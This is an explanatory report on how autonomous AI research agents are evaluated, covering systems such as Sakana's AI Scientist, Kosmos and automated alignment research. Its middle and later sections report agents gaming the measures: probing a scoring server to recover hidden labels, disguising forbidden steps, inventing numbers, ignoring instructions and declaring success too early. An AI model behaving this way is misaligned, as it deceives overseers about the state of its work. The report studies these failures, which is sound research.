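Time horizons also vary widely by type of work. METR found similar horizons for math and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen, partly because of the models' poor vision. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed, and METR doesn't know why, since better-paid jobs should take longer.

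Judgment is harder to score than code. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, a task from METR's own research. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best where a program can check the answer, so a benchmark with automatic scoring tends to cover the skills models have been trained on most.

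None of METR's horizon tasks lets the agent talk to a person. METR points out that this makes very long horizons ambiguous. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can do a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives, or with none. For the same reason, a longer horizon doesn't show how much less human help an agent needs. METR expects that an agent that needs half as many interventions will fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

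## Evaluations of automated AI-scientist systems

In METR's benchmarks, a person picks each task and defines success. An AI-scientist pipeline has to choose a worthwhile question, run the experiments, interpret the results and write them up. Evaluating one therefore tests autonomous AI on the parts of research that people find hardest to hand over. Most published evaluations cover systems from 2024 and 2025, and in nearly all of them people did more of the work than "autonomous" suggests.

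### The loop in Sakana's AI Scientist

The best-known pipeline is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released in August 2024. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe how it works. A person first supplies a code template, for example a script that trains a small language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes. The system then goes through these steps:

1. A language model proposes research ideas and scores each one for interest, novelty and feasibility.
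2. The system searches a database of papers and drops ideas that are too close to published work.
3. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs the experiments. If the code crashes or takes too long, Aider gets the error message and tries again, up to four times. It then plans the next experiment from the results, for up to five rounds.
4. Aider plots the results and writes the paper section by section from its own notes.
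5. The system looks for related papers to cite, removes repetition and compiles the paper.
6. Another model reviews the paper using the form of the NeurIPS conference, and its review can inform the next round of ideas.

Each generated paper cost less than $15. Lu and colleagues reported that some of the papers scored above the acceptance threshold of a top machine-learning conference, but the scores came from the system's own automated reviewer. They had tested this reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. However, it accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers.

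### An outside test

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system with GPT-4o to study ways to make recommendation algorithms use less energy. They gave it two ideas and it added ten of its own. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and the other seven became papers.

Four of the seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Four had faults such as missing figures or a placeholder where the conclusions should have been. The median paper cited five works, and only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. The system labeled all 12 ideas as novel, including a well-known training technique and the two ideas that the researchers had supplied knowing they were not new. In one experiment, the code was supposed to compare four settings of a method but used the same setting every time and never reran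 the baseline. The paper then reported an improvement that the method, by design, cannot produce.

The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers, but it was unreliable. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted, and it missed the most serious faults in the original seven.

Running the model cost $42, or $6 per paper. People spent 15 hours writing the template and about ten hours on ideas, review and refinement, or about three and a half hours per paper, not counting five hours of installation. Beel and colleagues estimate that a paper of this quality would take an experienced researcher 10 to 20 hours and an undergraduate 20 to 40, a speedup of 3 to 11 times.

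That speedup counts papers that few people would want, which Beel and colleagues compare to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. At most three of the seven had no wrong numbers, so human time averaged more than eight hours for each of those, and someone still had to identify them. A larger batch would have spread the 15 hours of template writing over more papers, but checking time would also have grown.

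### The second version and its workshop paper

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a template. It writes several variants of an experiment in parallel, sets crashed ones aside for debugging, and builds on the most promising. It works through four stages, from a first working prototype to tests that remove one component at a time.

Sakana AI submitted three papers generated by The AI Scientist-v2 to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results, which received 43 submissions. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed with the organizers in advance.

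Nobody edited the code or the text, but people made several choices. They gave the system the workshop's theme. After it proposed about 20 ideas, they rewrote the prompt to ask for practical applications and got about 20 more. They picked three of the 40 or so, ran each several times, and chose the best manuscript for each. They compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. These choices probably took little time compared with doing the research, but they required someone who could recognize a good idea and a good paper.

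The team wanted to know whether the system could get any paper through review, so the result isn't a success rate. Yamada and colleagues report that workshops accept 60% to 80% of submissions, which means about two of three ordinary submissions would have passed.

The accepted paper reported that a change to neural network training did not help the networks combine familiar parts in new ways. Reviewers liked its clear account of a negative result. The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. One claim also contradicted the paper's own figure. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for a main conference.

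In March 2026, *Nature* published *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada et al., 2026), a paper on the project, which Sakana AI describes as the result of a year and a half of work. Yamada and colleagues warn that such systems could overload reviewers and add noise to the scientific literature.

### A conference for AI authors

Three papers are too few to show how success varies with human involvement. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe a larger sample in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. They organized a conference in October 2025 that required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. It received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three AI models reviewed each complete paper, human experts also reviewed the 79 with the best scores, and the organizers accepted 48.

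Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing the experiments, analyzing the data and writing. The table shows their answers. The last column is calculated from the previous two.

| AI's share of the work, as reported by the authors | Share of submissions | Share of accepted papers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% | about 12% |
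| More than half at every stage, but under 95% at one or more | 33.4% | 40.4% | about 23% |
| Less than half at one or more stages | 43.3% | 44.7% | about 20% |

Papers with almost no human involvement did worst, but papers where people led at least one stage did no better than papers where AI did most of the work throughout. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that paper quality does not rise steadily with human involvement.

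The difference could be due to chance. About seven of the 59 papers in the top row were accepted. If human involvement made no difference, about 11 acceptances would be expected, and seven or fewer would occur about one time in 12. Authors also reported their own involvement, and those who took less care over a paper may have left more of it to AI.

People contributed more to the early stages than to analysis and writing. Most used general-purpose chatbots and agents. Fewer used dedicated pipelines such as the one in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which starts from an existing paper and tries to improve on it. Only about a sixth of accepted papers used a specialized research agent.

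An automatic search failed to find at least one cited work in 56% of the submissions. Authors also complained of exaggerated results, faulty code and a lack of original ideas.

### Why acceptance is a weak test

Reviewers often disagree about human papers too. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) gives a baseline of 35% disagreement for two committees that each accept 22.7% of papers at random (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Real committees do only somewhat better. In the NeurIPS experiment that Lu and colleagues used for their human figures, two committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about 27% of them, which corresponds to a human accuracy of 73%. A paper that one committee rejected had a 17% chance of being accepted by the other.

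When a paper costs $15 to produce, even a 17% chance that one committee will accept what another would normally reject matters, because someone can submit many papers. With six such papers, the chance that at least one is accepted would be about 67%. Picking the best of several runs raises the odds further, and a reader who sees only the accepted paper can't tell how many others there were.

Reviewers also judge a paper's text and rarely check the work behind it. The workshop reviewers did not mention the overlap between training and test data, which the team found by looking at the code. AI reviewers also disagreed with each other and with a human reviewer. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave the Agents4Science papers an average of 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 4.2. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or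 that the authors had reported only favorable results.

Acceptance also doesn't account for the time spent on review. In the simple model of delegation, the person who hands over a task reviews the result, but a conference's reviewers are volunteers, so whoever submits an unchecked paper leaves that work to them. A sound paper may also be of no use to anyone. A better test of value would be whether other researchers build on the result, which takes years to find out.

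### Where four attempts broke

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at automated research in unusual detail, including the failures that published papers normally leave out. Trehan and Chopra built a pipeline of six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Code doing the programming and much of the writing. The pipeline generated ideas by combining pairs of published papers. Before the first three attempts, Trehan and Chopra asked the researchers who wrote those papers for comments.

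The first project, on AI players that learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi, never got going. The agent kept going back to an outdated version of the game's software, against instructions, and put the whole project in one file that it described as a quick skeleton.

The second combined two methods for planning under uncertainty. Training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, so the agent replaced the new method with a simpler standard one. The test it had chosen was also too easy to compare the new system with the baseline, since both got a perfect score.

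The third project tried a new way to train a model of an environment. The plan used a fixed dataset, although the method it built on has to learn by acting in the environment. The agent then fed in zeros instead of rewards, and the baseline performed 95% below its published level.

The fourth project tested whether a chatbot's inconsistent answers reveal that someone is trying to trick it into breaking its rules. The method missed 85% to 98% of such attempts. The pipeline then refocused the project on explaining why the method fails, and Agents4Science accepted the paper. Trehan and Chopra had picked this idea because it looked feasible. It needed only data analysis, whereas two of the failed projects required complicated training code.

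Trehan and Chopra list six recurring failures. The table gives an example of each and adds another failure, invented numbers, which Beel and colleagues found.

| Failure | Example | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling back on familiar tools | Outdated game software, against instructions | The code did not run |
| Drifting to an easier task | A standard method in place of the new planner | An AI check of the results |
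| Losing track of earlier decisions | New settings in place of the planned ones | People could not tell which settings an experiment had used |
| Declaring success too soon | A positive write-up of faulty output | People looked at the results themselves |
| Lacking expert know-how | A baseline 95% below its published level | An AI check of the results |
| Designing weak experiments | A test on which every method scored perfectly | An AI check of the results |
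| Inventing numbers | Wrong results in four of seven papers | People compared the papers with the experiments |

AI checks caught several of these failures, but only after the experiments had run. Some were foreseeable. Experts had warned before the second project began that it would need a lot of computing power and be hard to debug, but the pipeline never dealt with the warning. A short human review of the plan might have saved the whole run. The AI had more trouble catching overstated results, because the agents that judged them often relied on summaries from the agents that had produced the results.

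On the conference's form, Trehan and Chopra credited AI with at least 95% of the design, execution and writing of the accepted paper. People caught faulty output and weak statistics that the pipeline had missed, and they edited the draft twice with Claude Code, the second time to tone down its claims. This was a tiny share of the work, but without it the paper would have been misleading. AI's share of the work is therefore a poor guide to how much a paper depended on people, and some papers in the top row of the Agents4Science table may have had similar human help.

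The study is limited because Trehan and Chopra tested each idea in only one or two runs, did not measure how often each failure occurred, and used models from 2025.

### Kosmos and 12-hour runs

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, is the strongest case for long autonomous runs in science. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe runs of up to 12 hours on data from fields such as neuroscience, genetics and materials science. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad question. In each cycle, the system starts up to ten tasks, each a data analysis or a literature search, and adds summaries of the results to a shared record called a world model. It uses this record to choose the next tasks, which keeps a long run coherent.

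In an average run, the system performed 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, wrote 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. It then produced three or four reports, with every statement linked to the analysis or paper it came from. The scientist cannot steer the system during the run.

Mitchener and colleagues measured accuracy by asking outside scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the original code or sources. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages they published.

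| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

About four in ten of the interpretations, which are what a reader takes away from a report, were wrong. Only 19 were evaluated, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The evaluators also had to assume that the facts behind each interpretation were right. Some of those facts were wrong, so fewer interpretations would hold up in practice. Mitchener and colleagues note that the system makes excessively strong claims and tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance.

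Some of Kosmos's analyses were very good. In a search for proteins that affect scarring of the heart muscle, Kosmos and human analysts each identified 32 proteins from the same data, and 31 were the same. Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries and count four of them as new contributions. The other three reproduced results that people had already found. People chose the questions and collected or prepared the data. Early runs on several of the datasets gave different results depending on how people had processed the data.

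### What the later hours added

Seven academic groups that worked with Edison judged the findings after 5, 10 and 20 cycles and reported that the number of valuable findings rose linearly with the number of cycles. But the estimated time a human team would have needed to produce the findings only about doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20.

If cycles take about equal time, five of them last roughly three hours. A three-hour limit would then have kept about half the value of a 12-hour run, and the scientist could have used the early results to choose what to investigate in the next run. Four three-hour runs might produce more than one 12-hour run, but they could also repeat each other's work, and the scientist would have to read four sets of reports.

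In one of the seven studies, on Alzheimer's disease, the system ran for 35 cycles, but the team found the report from cycle 8 more coherent than the final one. The team rewrote the cycle 8 titles and summaries by hand, then had the system produce a new report from those and the analyses of all 35 cycles. The later cycles supplied useful evidence, but a person had to choose the narrative it supported. This is a single case, so it can't show that long runs usually lose focus.

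### Where the "six months" comes from

Using two methods, Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a 20-cycle run does the equivalent of about six months of a scientist's work.

One estimate adds up the tasks. It assumes that a person needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for a data analysis, and works 174 hours a month. For an average run, this gives

(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 ≈ 4.1 months.

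Like OpenAI's agent-workdays, this estimate counts effort whether or not it produced a useful result. People also don't read 1,500 papers in full to answer one question. If a scientist read 150, the same formula would give 2.1 months.

For the other estimate, the seven groups judged that their own labs would have needed 6.14 months on average, with a standard deviation of 2.49. Some group members co-authored the paper. Mitchener and colleagues asked how much calendar time the work would take under the lab's usual workflow without AI tools, and separately how many full-time staff would work on it. Six calendar months could mean three person-months of work if one person spent half their time on the project, or more than ten if 1.7 people worked on it full time. The groups also estimated these times rather than measuring them.

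The phrase "without AI tools" matters most, because the value of a long autonomous run depends on how it compares with supervised use. If a scientist steered the same agents through all 202 tasks and spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take 67 hours, compared with about 700 by hand. After an autonomous run, the scientist would instead have to check the reports, which contain three or four sets of findings with about 25 claims each, or roughly 88 claims in all. At 20 minutes per claim, this would take 29 hours. The autonomous run would therefore save 38 hours over supervised use, which is still a large gain but only about a twentieth of the time the work would take by hand.

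More careful checking could cancel the gain. If the scientist spent two hours redoing the analysis behind each data claim, checking would take about 108 hours. This comparison is unfavorable to the long run, since a supervisor might also want to redo the key analyses. But a supervisor could also skip many of the 202 tasks after seeing the first results. Nobody has timed either arrangement, and these figures exclude data preparation.

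### Co-Scientist and the laboratory

Google's AI co-scientist leaves more of the work to people. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), a scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. The instructions can range from one sentence to hundreds of earlier papers. Several agents based on Google's Gemini models then propose hypotheses, criticize and improve them, and rank them in a tournament. Scientists can give feedback on the hypotheses, and they choose which ones to test.

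*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) summarizes how researchers tested the system in biomedicine. The system proposed existing drugs, alone and in combination, as treatments for acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, and scientists tested them on cells in the laboratory. Researchers also used it to find new drug targets and explain how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

A laboratory test is harder to pass by luck or good writing than peer review, because the cells' response to the drug does not depend on what the paper says. Still, many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish do not help patients, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* warns against mistaking a testable hypothesis for a scientific discovery.

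A cap on run length would probably be less of a drawback for this kind of work than for Kosmos. Scientists see the proposals before anyone acts on them, and laboratory experiments can take weeks, so the total time hardly depends on whether the agents debate for two hours or 20. The cap would matter if longer debates produced much better hypotheses.

### Which failures persist in 2026

Crashes have become less common. In Beel and colleagues' test of a 2024 system, five of the 12 experiments failed. Liu and colleagues' pipeline, running on a 2026 model, produced a valid paper without human help on eight of ten topics. The comparison is rough because the topics differed.

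Overstated conclusions have been a more persistent problem. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a position paper from June, argues that AI scientists defend general claims that their own data contradicts. The same weakness made interpretation the least accurate part of the Kosmos reports.

People still check important papers that AI systems help produce. *The Agentic Scientist* (October 2026) describes a system that helped extend a method for training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard training algorithm. The resulting paper was accepted as a main-conference talk at ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, after people had thoroughly verified and edited it. Its human authors stress that they used the system as a tool and did not submit its output unaltered. As with Trehan and Chopra's paper, acceptance doesn't show how good the system's draft was before people worked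 on it.

No evaluation from the second half of 2026 appears to have repeated Beel and colleagues' count of errors, or the statement-by-statement check of Kosmos, with the newest models. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (July 2026) compares both versions of Sakana's system with other pipelines, but uses a panel of AI models as reviewers. A panel can balance a strict model against a generous one, but it can still miss faults visible only in the code or the data.

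Overstated claims outlast crashes, perhaps because a crash produces an error message that the agent can use to try again, while an unjustified conclusion produces no such signal. A reviewer has to know the subject to notice one. Research on automated alignment avoids part of this problem by using questions where a program can score every attempt.

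## Autonomous research where results can be checked

The best-documented research of this kind is an Anthropic project in which agents spent 800 cumulative hours on an open problem in AI safety. The problem, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues call weak-to-strong supervision in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, is how to train a capable model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. It is a small-scale version of the problem people may later face in supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

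In the main experiment, the models learned to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The small teacher model labeled the training examples, often wrongly, and a student model about eight times its size had to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

W is the teacher's performance, C is the student's performance when trained on correct labels, and S is its performance with the method under test. If W is 60% accuracy, C is 80% and S is 70%, the student has recovered half the gap between W and C.

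Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best of these recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent proposed ideas, trained models, sent its predictions to a server that returned the score, and shared its findings with the other agents on a forum.

The comparison favors the agents because the two people had about 112 hours between them, assuming eight-hour days, and were adjusting existing methods. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so the 97% is the best of many attempts on the same test data. On new data, which is a more informative test, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on a math dataset and 47% on a coding dataset, about twice the human baseline. Their second-best method recovered 75% on math but made the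 student worse on coding.

### What people did, and what the agents did to the score

Nobody steered the agents during the run, but people chose a starting direction for each one. For example, they suggested that one agent use interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, and that another change the weight given to different training examples. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their best score was a little under three times the human baseline, compared with more than four times with the hints. In preliminary tests, agents did worse with more detailed guidance, such as a fixed workflow to follow or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, because they could not change course as easily after an early failure.

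Wen and colleagues did not test supervised use, in which a person watches the results and responds to them, so the project can't show how much it would have achieved. But five minutes of supervision for every agent-hour would have taken 67 hours.

The researchers had tried to make the datasets hard to game, but the agents found tricks the researchers had not predicted. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, which was to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs against tests and read off the answer. Agents also used the scoring server to discover hidden labels. They changed their prediction for one test example and resubmitted, and a higher score meant that the new answer was right. A cap on submissions stopped such tricks only when it was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic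 says it detected and disqualified these entries.

One of the agents' methods failed to transfer to production. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, it improved results by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's public summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it had recovered 78% of the gap, well short of the best method's result. They suspect they applied it badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's judgments. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

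People chose the problem, built the datasets, defined the score and looked for cheating. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them, but they don't give the hours.

### Ten measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied a similar approach to ten known faults in AI behavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained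 a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the outcome.

Each attempt was a fresh session, and the agent kept notes in a file on what it had already tried, so limiting the length of a session would have made little difference. Requiring a person to look at the results between sessions would have slowed the work a great deal.

The score measured how far a method closed the gap to perfect performance on three to five benchmarks, combined as a geometric mean. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents had to make progress on every benchmark. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know about one additional benchmark, on which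 the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten faults.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. On three faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

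The people could not test and improve their ideas, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents scored roughly 150 methods per fault. If they worked at an even pace for 48 hours, they had tried about 20 by the time they passed the best human idea, which was the best of about four. A researcher who could try 20 versions with an agent's help might have done as well. The study did not test that way of working, which a limit on autonomous runs would still allow.

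Thirty runs that began with one of the researchers' proposals did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This seems to conflict with the April project, where vague hints from people helped a lot. The proposals may have made little difference because all the August agents began by reading a shared survey of earlier methods, which helped them in the same way as the hints. In a single test run without the survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%.

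The researchers checked all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. In the others, the agent had either tried to disguise a forbidden step or used training data that copied a benchmark's format. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. However, the final check used the same model as the agents, so it may have missed cheating that the model doesn't recognize.

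Another test came closer to real use than April's failed transfer. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, and tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and reached 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent had been optimizing for this same audit, so the method might do less well against faults outside the ten.

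### Choosing between ideas without a score

These agents could risk trying poor ideas because each one took half an hour of training to test. When a test takes months, someone has to choose good ideas before running it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make such choices. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced safety researchers preferred.

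The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. Random guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of about five points, so 60% is only just better than chance. Nearly all the other models could not be distinguished from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents, so being a stronger agent does not clearly make a model a better judge of proposals.

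The experts also found the task hard. Before they discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%, barely above chance. After they discussed their differences in pairs, it rose to 68% for judgments in which they were strongly confident. It reached 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The benchmark thus covers the choices on which experts agree most, and they probably agree less on ordinary choices.

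The models could not discuss anything, and a reader on the forum LessWrong doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. The labels also record which proposal experts preferred, and a project that experts like can still fail. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two proposals for the same question focus too much on how closely each one answers it.

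Anthropic argues that agents might make up for poor research taste by trying so many ideas that some will work. This argument depends on each idea taking few resources to test.

### Proofs that a program can check

Among fields where results are easy to check, mathematics has the most reliable test. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, includes a program that checks that every step follows from the one before. Anyone who trusts this program can know a proof is correct without reading it.

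Until recently, people had to do most of this checking. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. When another OpenAI model disproved a long-standing belief about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it. By August a model was doing more of the checking itself. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten new results that took about $2,000 of computation in total. People worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

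In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures of the field in every dimension. The models found the proof on October 18, and by the next day Lean, a program that checks proofs, had confirmed that it was correct. OpenAI published the proof and the Lean version on October 26, along with a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. Mathematicians still had to work out why the local smoothing conjecture was true and what else followed from it.

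### How many answers survive

Single successes don't show how often agents fail, but a larger study gives some idea. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a review of AI in formal mathematics, describes a study of 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system screened candidate answers, and human experts then evaluated them. Thirteen problems had valid answers. Five of these solutions (0.7% of the 700 conjectures) seemed to be new, and the other eight had already been published.

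Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives an example from January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems with Lean proofs. One of the problems, number 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The yield was much higher in October. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts covered about 9% of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Full solutions therefore came to about 6% of the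 problems attempted. The yield differs from that of the Erdős study because the models were newer and the lists of problems were different.

The work was autonomous in the ordinary sense. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues put the average cost of a result very roughly between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost including failures would be about 11 times that. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the other prompts contained.

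Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. By October 10 OpenAI had also repaired 14 more manuscripts, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for new mathematics. People found the errors in these 17 manuscripts within four days, so 17 is only a lower limit on the number with errors.

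About 42% of the manuscripts had Lean proofs of their main results. People still had to confirm that the formal statements in these proofs matched the original problems, which is usually much less work than reading a proof. Leech and colleagues found on October 10 that nobody had yet done this. The other 58% needed expert readers. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge, notes that the work of checking falls on mathematicians outside OpenAI. Counting only OpenAI's own time would therefore understate the work the run required.

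### Why cheap checking makes long runs pay

A 9% success rate would be useless for most delegated work, because a person would spend more time rejecting bad results than the good ones saved. It is acceptable in mathematics because a program can do the rejecting. As in the delegation formula, p is the chance of success and r the review time. Let e be the share of wrong attempts that get past an automatic check. The review time for each correct result is then

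r × [p + (1 − p)e] / p.

The table uses illustrative values of 5% for p and 30 minutes for r, and assumes that the person spots every wrong result that gets through.

| Wrong attempts that pass the automatic check | Share of passing attempts that are right | Review time per correct result |
|---|---|---|
| All (no automatic check) | 5% | 10 hours |
| 10% | 34% | 87 minutes |
| 1% | 84% | 36 minutes |
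| 0.1% | 98% | 31 minutes |

Without an automatic check, running agents longer produces more results to review, and each correct one still takes ten hours of human time. With a good check, agents can make failed attempts all night and take up almost no human time. The check also catches errors and lets the agent respond to them, which is part of a supervisor's job. Stopping the agent every hour so that a person can look for errors would therefore add little except delay.

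The benefit depends on how reliable the check is, especially when few attempts are right. If 0.5% of attempts are right instead of 5%, a check that lets through 1% of wrong attempts produces about two wrong results for every right one. Agents that try hundreds of methods will also find ones that exploit flaws in the check, as Wen and colleagues' agents did within days. Lean is much harder to exploit than a benchmark score, which is one reason autonomous runs have succeeded so visibly in mathematics.

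### How much research can be checked this way

No study appears to have measured what share of research can be checked this easily and reliably. The successful cases differ considerably in how much work they leave to people.

| Work | What a program checks | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Predictions against hidden labels | Whether the method cheats, and whether it works on other data and larger models |
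| The ten measurable failures | Behavior on several benchmarks | Whether the benchmarks reflect behavior in real use |
| Proofs in Lean | Every logical step | Whether the statement is the intended one, and whether the result is new and important |
| Choosing between research proposals | Nothing | The whole question |

The speed of a test matters as well as its reliability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents could try 150 methods because training took half an hour. Some harmful behavior may appear only when a model works as an agent for days. If a single test took two days, the 48-hour budget would cover one attempt per agent, and choosing a good idea at the start would matter far more. Other failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet, so agents have no score to optimize.

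Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that some important alignment research tasks are both fuzzy and hard to supervise. Their main worry, ahead of failure or sabotage, is that agents might produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. In the formula, this is the case where the person misses the same errors as the automatic check, and longer runs produce more wrong results that people believe.

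Wen and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect the main constraint on alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations. People can do more of that work once agents take over the well-specified problems. A good general solution to weak-to-strong supervision might also let people train agents to judge fuzzier work. The disagreement is largely over whether people can devise trustworthy scores for enough of the important questions. The failed transfer to Sonnet 4 shows that a high score on a small version of a problem doesn't guarantee success on the real one.

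By Amdahl's law, if programs can check a fifth of the work in a project, even instant and free agents would speed up the whole project by a factor of only 1.25. People can increase that share by building new benchmarks and writing more mathematics in Lean, but good benchmarks take work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accepted each of theirs only after extensive validation, and expect that people will have to keep revising them as models improve and the tasks become too easy.

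## Records of agent use inside AI companies

AI companies use their newest agents for real research, much of which no program can score. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how that work goes. The tasks aren't a representative sample of research, because researchers at both companies choose what to hand over. The companies also choose which figures to release and use their own models for much of the rating.

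### Running time and attention

OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. More than two-thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

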